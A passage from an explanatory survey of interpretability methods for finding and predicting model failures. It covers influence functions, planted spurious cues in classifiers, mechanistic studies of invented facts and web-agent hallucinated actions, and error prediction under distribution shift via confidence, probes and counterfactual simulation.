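Influence functions estimate how a model would have behaved if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without that example would answer the question directly, but doing this for each of a million images would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang popularised a shortcut from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If the trained weights θ̂ minimise the average loss L over n examples, leaving out example z changes them by about

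(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The loss on a test input then changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If this is negative, removing z would reduce the model's error on the test input, so z may have helped to cause the failure.

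For example, suppose a model outputs the same number θ for every patient and is trained with the loss ½(y − θ)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the average label. If nine patients are labelled 0 and a tenth is mislabelled 1, θ̂ is 0.1. H is 1 and the gradient for the mislabelled patient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the formula predicts that removing her would change θ by −0.9/10 = −0.09, to 0.01. Retraining without her gives 0.

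The estimate is close because this loss has a single minimum and training reached it. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. H is also too big to compute exactly, since it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates are often poor for deep networks. Barez and colleagues also cover a later interpretation, in which the formula estimates the "proximal Bregman response", roughly how the model would shift if training continued from its current weights with less emphasis on z and a penalty on large changes. Their survey includes alternatives that use many retrained models, or copies of the model saved during training.

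Even a perfect estimate of how removing each training image would affect a prediction may not identify a shortcut. If the classifier learned from thousands of check-up images to associate pacemakers with healthy lungs, removing any one of them would barely change the prediction. A person would still have to look at the images ranked as most influential and notice the pacemakers.

### Planted bugs

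To test whether explanations help people find bugs, researchers can plant the bugs themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of backgrounds without animals correctly, so it had learned to use the background.

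Fifteen attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, produced maps that closely resembled a map of the background alone, with structural similarity between 0.78 and 0.98 (1 means identical). Against a simpler mask that covered the whole background evenly, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1.

The methods did not reveal wrong labels. When Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like maps from a network trained on the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This is unsurprising, because the maps show only the image and not its label.

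Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model highlighted something unexpected, but many didn't reject the model. They rejected models trained on wrong labels much more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

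### When nobody suspects the cue

The birds and dogs were an easier case because the images contained the misleading background and the researchers knew to look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if adding the cue to images the model had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, and as normal if it moved at most 10%.

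The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map's similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. On the X-rays, the similarity was higher for the reliant model with every method, but only by 0.01 to 0.21. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

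An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only untagged images. On these, three of the four methods produced visibly different maps for the reliant and normal models, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. But the engineer has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

In a second user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated models with or without a warning about possible shortcuts. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, another saw training images ranked by influence functions, and a third saw results from TCAV, which measures whether the output rises when the activations move towards a concept defined by example images. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings for the reliant model.

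| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the reliant model. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a 3 and the normal model a 4, so those explanations had some effect, but a 3 would not stop a hospital from installing the reliant model. Participants who saw the influence ranking gave both models a 3, so the ranking seems to have made them warier in general. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV rejected the reliant model, and TCAV can test for a tag only if someone has already thought to supply pictures of tags.

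*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal unknown cues. A good score shows that the explanations contain some trace of the cue, but not that a person would notice it.

Newer work has extended the planted-cue design to other kinds of model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for text, in which researchers plant words, confirm that the model uses them and check whether the attributions rank them near the top. *GridVQA-X* (2026) generates images and questions that isolate background and keyword shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures. But nobody seems to have repeated the 200-person study on a current model, so the evidence about what people do with these explanations comes mostly from older image classifiers.

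### A planted cue traced through the network

Researchers can also compare attribution and mechanistic methods directly by planting a cue in the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% if the actor's name from the negative reviews replaced the original one. When 1% contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review in which the name conflicted with the sentiment.

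Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of activation patching to trace the effect to the first MLP layer and a few attention heads near the end of the network. (Each attention layer has several heads, which move information separately.) When they copied only the activations along this route from a review with the "bad" actor into one with a random name, they reproduced 57% of the lost accuracy on positive reviews. Conflicting names reduced accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but by only 6 after the researchers switched off the heads responsible. This barely changed accuracy on ordinary reviews.

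The researchers then used the heads to score words in the input, and compared the scores with those from LIME and integrated gradients. LIME separated planted names from random ones about as well as the new method, measured by AUC-ROC, but it needed 3,000 runs of the model per review instead of one. The advantage of the mechanistic analysis was that it identified heads the researchers could switch off.

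### Searching for cues in the training data

Planted cues cannot show whether a method would find a cause that nobody had thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such causes without looking inside the model. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains the word *never*", each written as a line of code. A program then keeps the patterns associated with a label in two separate samples of the data.

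Such an association doesn't show that the classifier uses the pattern. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that the sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model could learn the task without using this pattern. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava have one language model remove it from real examples while preserving their meaning, and a second language model check the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, they count the pattern as one the classifier uses.

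The method confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. RoBERTa ignored cues for contradiction that BERT relied on, so studying the data alone would have given the wrong diagnosis for one of the two models. On film reviews, the method found no pattern that the classifiers used.

To repair the classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer on data in which the patterns no longer predicted the labels. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a separate test for reliance on word overlap. The main shortcuts they found on MNLI, word overlap and negation, were already well known, so the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text about them. The method also works only for patterns that someone can write as code.

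### Invented facts

Researchers had not planted the cause of the failure that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it said basketball. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name they had made up, it said it didn't know. In their attribution graphs, a group of "can't answer" internal features is active by default, and internal features for known entities suppress it. A very simplified version is

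refusal = ReLU(1 − k)

where k is the strength of the "known entity" signal. Refusal is thus an example of encoded absence, since it depends on the model not recognising the name. The model can go wrong if it recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact the user wants. For example, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

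Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by activating the known-entity features on the question about Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess. Ferrando's *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) supports the account in a different model, where steering could cause wrongful refusals or make the model invent details about people it didn't know. The experiments used sparse autoencoders from a version of the model before chat training, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training reused an existing recognition mechanism.

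A small follow-up, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that the model sometimes placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering still worked despite this error, as we would expect if the signal tracks familiarity rather than accuracy. The follow-up also found the relevant features spread across layers 4 to 10, whereas Ferrando's recognition signal peaked at layer 9.

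These experiments show that a mistaken recognition signal can cause invented answers, but not what proportion of a chatbot's invented answers it causes. They also don't provide a simple fix, because weakening the signal would make the model refuse more of the questions it can answer correctly.

### Web agents that invent page elements

Models that act over many steps are harder to study. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Of 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinations. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, the model tried to type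 into a search field that was not on its list.

Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words the later layers made most likely. In hallucinated actions, these layers converged on "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which are sensible things to look for on a website but weren't available on that page. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted hallucinations with an AUC-ROC of 0.80 before the model generated any text. The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to its activations, and also tried amplifying attention heads and weakening MLP layers.

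| Intervention | Hallucinations corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best change to attention heads and MLPs | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Steering | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering, with the list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at twice the strength, original format | 0% | 96.9% |

At this dataset's hallucination rate, steering would reduce hallucinations from about 33% of actions to 9.5% in the original format and 18% in the new format, which only replaced a JSON list with a numbered one. The samples were small. Steering corrected 35 of 41 hallucinations in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one. An action counted as corrected if it appeared on the list, even if it didn't help with the task.

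Aghzal and colleagues could not find a circuit that explained the failures. Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they added noise to the task description, so the list mattered. But they couldn't tell which property of the list led to the choice. Restoring all the activations at the last layer recovered 0.36 of the probability, while restoring a single layer's attention or MLP output recovered at most 0.08. In about half of the valid steps, corrupting the list had no effect because the model had already used the same page element and could copy it from its history. This is another case of the OR problem, in which either of two sources can supply the answer.

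They also had no good clean and corrupted pairs for patching. When they removed the model's chosen action from the list, it hallucinated only 38% of the time. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in just 28% of cases, and were often on quite different pages. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features did not help either, because the features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder needed training on agents' activity instead of ordinary text, though they tested only one autoencoder at one layer.

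### Where to look and where to edit

Finding the components behind a failure may not tell an engineer which ones to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues made this objection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Meng and colleagues had earlier used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in the middle layers of language models, and then edited those layers to change the facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name a subject, restores the clean activations at one layer and measures how far the probability of the correct answer recovers.

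Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit depended heavily on the choice of layer, but tracing results were of very little help in choosing it. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, we would expect an edit to work best at the layer where tracing has the largest effect. But an edit at one layer can make up for a mistake at another. For example, if h₁ copies the input, h₂ copies h₁ and the output copies h₂, an engineer can correct a mistake in h₁ by changing h₂.

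Guo, Syed and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the result depends on how researchers locate the components. They distinguished components that strongly affect the output from components that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question's format changed, and made it harder for the models to relearn the old facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch showed a case where edits at random locations worked as well as edits anywhere else, so a successful edit is not good evidence that its location caused the behaviour.

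The results for the web agents fit the original objection. Adjusting the ten attention heads with the largest effects in single-component tests, together with the MLPs that had most consistently caused hallucinations, corrected only 4.4% of hallucinations. Amplifying every head in layer 22 and weakening nearby MLPs corrected 8.9%, although most of these components had little effect individually. For the planted actors, however, localisation did lead to a working repair, probably because a few heads produced most of the effect.

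### Would reading the failures have been enough?

| Case | Was the cause unsuspected? | Did an intervention confirm it? | Did a repair generalise? | Would reading failures suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues | Only by the unwarned users, who missed it | Yes, by adding the tag | No repair tried | Only if tags appeared in other classes |
| Actors' names, Eshuijs and colleagues | No, the researchers planted it | Yes | Tested only on the planted names | Probably |
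| Text patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava | Mostly not, though the program had no list of cues | Yes, by editing the text | Yes, to a separate test | For candidates, not for confirmation |
| Invented facts, Lindsey and colleagues | The mechanism was | Yes | No repair reported | For the pattern, not the mechanism |
| Invented page elements, Aghzal and colleagues | No, the pattern was known | Partly | Only partly, after a change of format | Yes, for the pattern |

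Someone reading the web agent's failures would soon notice all the missing search boxes. They could also block every hallucination without examining the model's internals, by having a program check each action against the list and request a replacement for any that isn't on it. This wouldn't explain why the agent prefers searching, but it is a simpler safeguard than steering and doesn't break valid actions.

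Reading examples of a model's invented facts could suggest that familiar names are a risk, but it would not reveal that the model refuses by default and stops refusing when it recognizes a name. Knowing this mechanism is more useful to someone who trains the model than to someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic explanations are least useful for failures, because an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out most of a huge model, including the unusual cases where it fails. This is a good argument against relying on a general summary of a model, but an explanation of one failure can cover the unusual case. The article also recommends working with patterns across many neurons instead of individual components. The web-agent results partly support this,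 since steering worked far better than changing heads and MLPs, but it too lost much of its effect when the format changed.

Examining a model's errors can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut has caused some of them. If every tagged X-ray in a hospital's archive belongs to the same class, a classifier that relies on the tag will get those images right, and its mistakes won't reveal the shortcut. The shortcut will start causing errors when the tag appears on X-rays from another class, possibly at another hospital.

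## Whether behaviour will get worse on unfamiliar inputs

The second hospital wants to know whether the X-ray classifier will work as well there as it did for its developers. That question could mean four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Is this input unusual? | Familiar inputs for comparison, without labels | Distance from familiar activations; shifts in attributions |
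| Is this answer likely to be wrong? | The output or the activations, and usually labelled familiar examples | Confidence, probes, counterfactual simulation |
| How far will accuracy fall on this new dataset? | Inputs from the dataset, preferably with some labels | A labelled sample, thresholded confidence, agreement between models |
| What failures await on data that nobody has collected? | A hypothesis about what the model computes, and new inputs to test it | Mechanistic analysis followed by targeted tests |

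How unusual an input is doesn't determine whether a model will get it wrong. A model may easily classify a very unusual image from an unfamiliar scanner but misclassify an ordinary-looking image with a misleading hospital tag. Its accuracy on this year's images also doesn't establish how accurate it will be after the hospital replaces its scanners.

### Unusual inputs and doubtful answers

To detect unusual inputs, a developer can record a layer's activations on many familiar images and measure how far those of a new image lie from the average. A simple measure is

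d² = Σ (hᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ is the average of activation i on familiar images and σᵢ is how much it normally varies. If an activation that tracks brightness has an average of 10 and a σ of 1, an image with a value of 15 is 5 units away. The measure will flag every image from a brighter scanner, even if brightness has no effect on the classifier's answer. It can also miss a familiar tag on a familiar-looking lung when only the combination is new.

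Whether the answer is wrong is a separate question, and the cheapest evidence is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. For an answer of several tokens, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use the average log-probability

(1/n) Σ log cᵢ

where cᵢ is the probability of token i. Developers often adjust confidence with a temperature T, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

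A temperature that suits familiar data may not suit new data. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether an item's price fell within a given range. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 improved the AUC-ROC for spotting wrong answers from 0.793 to 0.804. When they changed the currency symbol, the same increase in temperature lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.631 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

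Confidence can also become less informative as the model gets worse. In another task, the model saw one worked example and then had to name the country a city is in, which it did correctly 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues then gave it two examples from a single country, which made it more likely to make mistakes on cities in other countries.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC of confidence (T = 2) |
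|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 |

Confidence worked very well when accuracy had hardly changed, but much less well on the examples from Suriname, where a warning would have been most useful.

### Estimating accuracy on a new dataset

If the second hospital can label a random sample of its own images, it should start by measuring the classifier's accuracy on that sample. If the classifier gets 320 of 400 images right, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about how the classifier works. The alternatives are for when labels are expensive or slow to arrive, as when a bank has to wait years to see who repays.

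Thresholded confidence predicts accuracy on new data using labels from familiar data only. Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 X-rays from a familiar hospital right. The developer chooses a confidence threshold that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceed, then counts how many images from a new hospital exceed it. If 780 of 1,000 do, the predicted accuracy is 78%. The prediction is good if confidence has the same relationship to correctness at both hospitals. But if the new hospital tags every image and the tag makes the classifier confidently answer "healthy", 950 images might exceed the threshold, giving a predicted accuracy of 95% while actual accuracy falls sharply.

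The rate at which two classifiers disagree puts a lower limit on their average error rate. When they give different labels to the same image, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the images, their error rates must add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rates are low, because two classifiers that have learned the same shortcut can agree on every image and both be wrong.

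A more ambitious version, called agreement-on-the-line, compares many pairs of models on familiar and new data. Suppose that pairs agreeing on 95% of familiar images agree on 85% of new ones, and that pairs agreeing on 90% agree on 75%. These points lie on the line

new = 2 × familiar − 105

If accuracy follows the same line, a model that is 92% accurate on familiar images should be 79% accurate on new ones. The developer can draw the line for agreement without labels, but needs labels to check that accuracy follows it. The method also requires several models, which the buyer of a single classifier usually lacks.

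With a single language model, a developer can instead compare several answers to the same question. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this on programming problems in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They used EigenScore, which is based on how widely the final activations of several attempted programs spread out. A narrow spread is supposed to mean that the model can solve the problem. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, EigenScore had an AUC-ROC of only 0.504, where 0.5 is chance, when predicting which algorithmic puzzles the model would mostly solve. Evidently, several similar programs can share a mistake. The model's average confidence that its programs were correct scored 0.877 on the same puzzles. On a collection of more practical tasks, EigenScore scored 0.658 and average confidence scored 0.670.

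### Do shifts in attributions add anything?

A bank can compute SHAP scores for last year's applicants and this year's, and check whether the scores have changed. For a linear model with independent inputs, each score is the column's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and last year's average for that column. Changes in a column therefore count in proportion to its weight, and changes in a column the model never uses, such as phone number, don't count at all. Comparing the inputs directly would count changes in every column equally.

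SHAP scores can also reveal a change in the inputs that doesn't show in the outputs. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 1 if an applicant has a steady income, x₂ is 1 if they have a clean credit record, and each is 0 otherwise. Last year, half the applicants had only a steady income and half had only a clean credit record, so every output was 1. This year, all the applicants have only a steady income. Every output is still 1, but the average SHAP score has risen from 0 to 0.5 for income and fallen from 0 to −0.5 for the credit record. An engineer who monitored only the outputs would have missed this change, but could also have found it by monitoring the input columns.

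None of this establishes whether accuracy has fallen, because SHAP computes its scores from the model and the inputs, without the correct answers. If a recession causes people with steady incomes to default, this year's applicants could look the same as last year's and receive identical SHAP scores, while many more of the bank's approvals turn out to be mistakes. A shift in attributions helps identify which input features are responsible for a change, but it can't replace evidence about errors.

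### Checking for a known mechanism

Huang and colleagues use a model's internals to predict its errors. If a model normally gets a task right by computing some intermediate variable, it is likely to make an error on a new input where it fails to compute that variable. In one of their tasks, the model has to complete prompts such as "Then, Emma and Noah were working at the school. Noah decided to give a book to" with the name that appears only once. A simple account of how it does this has one intermediate variable V, the position of the answer, which is either "first" or "second".

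They locate V with distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that copies part of a layer's activations instead of all of them. The part is a subspace, a set of directions given by the rows of a matrix Q. With r_base for the activations on one prompt and r_src for those on another, the patched activations are

r_inv = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

The first term keeps everything outside the subspace, and the second adds the other prompt's values inside it. If a layer had two activations and Q selected the first, patching a base of (1, 7) from a source of (−1, 3) would give (−1, 7).

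Training adjusts Q, but not the model's weights, so that the patched model gives the answers the account predicts. For example, if V is "first" in the source, the patched run should output the first name in the base prompt, whichever name the model would have given without the patch. The share of patched runs that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. For the name task, the subspace had 256 dimensions and lay between layers 9 and 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

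Counterfactual simulation then uses the located variable, V, to assess a new prompt. The researcher copies the new prompt's value of V into several familiar prompts and counts how often the answers correctly change or stay the same.

### One prediction by hand

Suppose the new prompts have Chinese names. In prompt A, Li Bai and Du Fu are working and Du Fu gives away the book. The model correctly answers "Li Bai", the name mentioned first. In prompt B, Wang Wei and Meng Haoran are working and Wang Wei gives away the book. The model again answers with the name mentioned first, "Wang Wei", which is wrong.

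The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is right. The model output the first name in both cases. So if its usual mechanism produced the answer, copying V into a familiar prompt should make the model output the first name there too. The results below are invented to show the calculation.

| Familiar prompt | Normal answer | Expected answer | With V from A | With V from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
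| Emma and Noah; Noah gives | Emma | Emma | Emma | Emma |
| Emma and Noah; Emma gives | Noah | Emma | Emma | Noah |
| Lucy and Jack; Jack gives | Lucy | Lucy | Lucy | Lucy |
| Lucy and Jack; Lucy gives | Jack | Lucy | Lucy | Jack |

Prompt A scores 4/4 = 1 and prompt B scores 2/4 = 0.5, so the method ranks the answer to B as more likely to be wrong. The model's activations did not clearly represent "first" in the usual place when it said "Wang Wei", whatever led it to that answer.

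If the model had misread prompt B and stored a clear "first" there, B would also have scored 1 and the method would have missed the error. Used this way, counterfactual simulation detects when the model departs from its usual mechanism, but not when that mechanism carries a wrong value. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position in the name task to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer. That would catch the error, but anyone who can work out the position from the prompt has already solved the task and could check the model's answer directly.

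### Results on ten shifted settings

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks: the names, the price ranges, the cities, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a task in which the model had to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They changed each task in two ways that kept the correct rule but made the model less accurate. For comparison, they tested confidence and probes trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

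The table covers seven of the ten settings. For confidence, it gives the best result across two temperatures and two ways of choosing the tokens. This slightly overstates how well confidence performs, because nobody could have known the best choice beforehand.

| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
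| Names: Chinese poets | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from Suriname | 90% → 78%* | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: added option "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

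*The paper's separate comparison of countries gives 72% for Suriname and 78% for Panama.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. As the model's accuracy in the city task fell from 89% to 72%, the method's AUC-ROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.947. With examples from Vietnam, it did no better than the model's confidence, so its advantage over confidence appeared only as the task became harder for the model.

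On familiar inputs, the case for using the method is much weaker. Confidence scored higher than the method on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785), and an ordinary probe scored higher on the price and Harry Potter tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that MMLU is difficult because its questions, on subjects from abstract algebra to international law, share little except their format. The variable they found for MMLU is the position of the chosen option, so checking it tests whether the model can turn a choice into a letter but reveals little about whether the model knows the subject.

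They also tried value probing, which trains a classifier to read V from the subspace and uses the classifier's certainty as the score. It needs less computation than counterfactual simulation because it avoids the extra runs of the model, but it was usually less accurate.

### What the method takes for granted

The method depends on someone already knowing the mechanism. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on these tasks, but nobody has such an account of how a classifier recognises pneumonia. They suggest that automated methods might propose mechanisms, and their MMLU results show that even a partial account is somewhat useful.

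The researcher also needs labelled familiar examples, to know which answers are right before training Q. Unlike a probe for correctness, counterfactual simulation doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which helps if the model rarely makes mistakes. But the researcher must be able to overwrite the model's activations, and must run the model an extra time for every familiar prompt used.

The rule that determines the right answer must also stay the same. Changing every dollar sign in the price task to another currency symbol keeps the rule the same, but giving the range in dollars and the price in pounds changes it, because the right answer then depends on an exchange rate. The model could make its usual comparison correctly and still give the wrong answer. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag has the same problem, since its usual mechanism causes the error.

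Finally, AUC-ROC measures only how well a score ranks answers, and a hospital or company needs to know more than that. Huang and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in practice a model with 96% accuracy makes only 40 mistakes in 1,000 answers. If a score flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it will flag 32 mistakes and 192 correct answers, so only about one warning in seven will be justified.

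### Larger models and computer code

Huang and colleagues have limited evidence from larger models. On the familiar version of the city task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and confidence scored 0.649. They did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation.

Campos and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each of its own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers ran the programs to find out which were correct, and tested how well different scores predicted whether the model's verdict was right. They trained the scores on one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another. The table gives the average AUC-ROC.

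| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on all the activations in a layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, both causal methods kept most of their accuracy in a new language. The value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a 95% margin of 0.021. Value probes trained on random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the improvement came from the particular directions the search found. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

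The methods failed under a larger change, when Campos and colleagues trained them on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained scores for Qwen fell to between 0.453 and 0.485, while confidence scored 0.552, barely better than guessing. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the causal methods reached 0.680 and 0.695, against 0.669 for confidence.

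The researchers also used the scores to predict whether the program itself was correct, regardless of the model's verdict. Under a change of language, the causal methods did no better than the best non-causal method for either model. Confidence performed almost as well after the change, going from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen and from 0.696 to 0.691 for gpt-oss. It deteriorated badly on the city task, however, so a developer can't know whether confidence will keep working without testing it on the relevant kind of change.

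Much of the probes' apparent success came from recognising hard problems. On familiar languages, a probe that used Qwen's activations from before the model had written any code predicted whether the program would be correct with an AUC-ROC of 0.891, while a probe on the finished program scored 0.886. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. These methods could help a developer decide which problems need careful testing, but they are of little use for choosing the best of ten programs for the same problem.

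### Why a probe can fail at the second hospital

Suppose the X-ray classifier has an activation c that is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and an activation s that is 1 for images from the emergency department's scanner and 0 otherwise. At the first hospital, every pneumonia patient went through that scanner and nobody else did, so c and s are always equal. A probe that computes (c + s)/2 identifies pneumonia perfectly there, as would a probe on c or s alone, so we can't use that hospital's data to tell the three probes apart.

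If a second hospital assigns patients to scanners at random, half the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it have s = 1. Patients with pneumonia then score 0.5 or 1, the others score 0 or 0.5, and the AUC-ROC falls from 1 to 0.875. If the hospital instead uses the s = 1 scanner for every patient without pneumonia and no one else, all patients score 0.5 and the probe can't distinguish the two groups.

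Some of the probes that Huang and colleagues trained at the last token of the prompt performed much worse when the prompts changed. On the price task, AUC-ROC dropped from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency changed. On the name task, it dropped from 0.822 to 0.444 when the prompt was rephrased as a story and a question, which means the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than not.

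Intervening on familiar inputs can sometimes show whether c or s is the better variable to probe. If changing c alters the classifier's output and changing s doesn't, a probe on c will probably predict the output better. Huang and colleagues prefer causal variables for this reason. This reasoning fails if the classifier itself uses s, because s then predicts the classifier's output well but pneumonia poorly.

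A related failure occurred in some layers of gpt-oss, where patching the subspace changed the model's verdict as intended in 91% to 95% of cases, but value probes on the same subspace scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. The subspace controlled whether the model said "Yes" or "No", but was almost no help in predicting whether that verdict was right. Huang and colleagues likewise found that some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

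### Circuits and sparse autoencoders outside their test data

A claim about a circuit also depends on the data and procedure that researchers used to test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for a version of the name task. The original researchers measured its faithfulness by disabling everything outside the circuit and calculating

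100 × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

where M is the full model's score for a name and F is the score with only the circuit working. If the full model favours the correct name by 4 and the circuit alone favours it by 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%.

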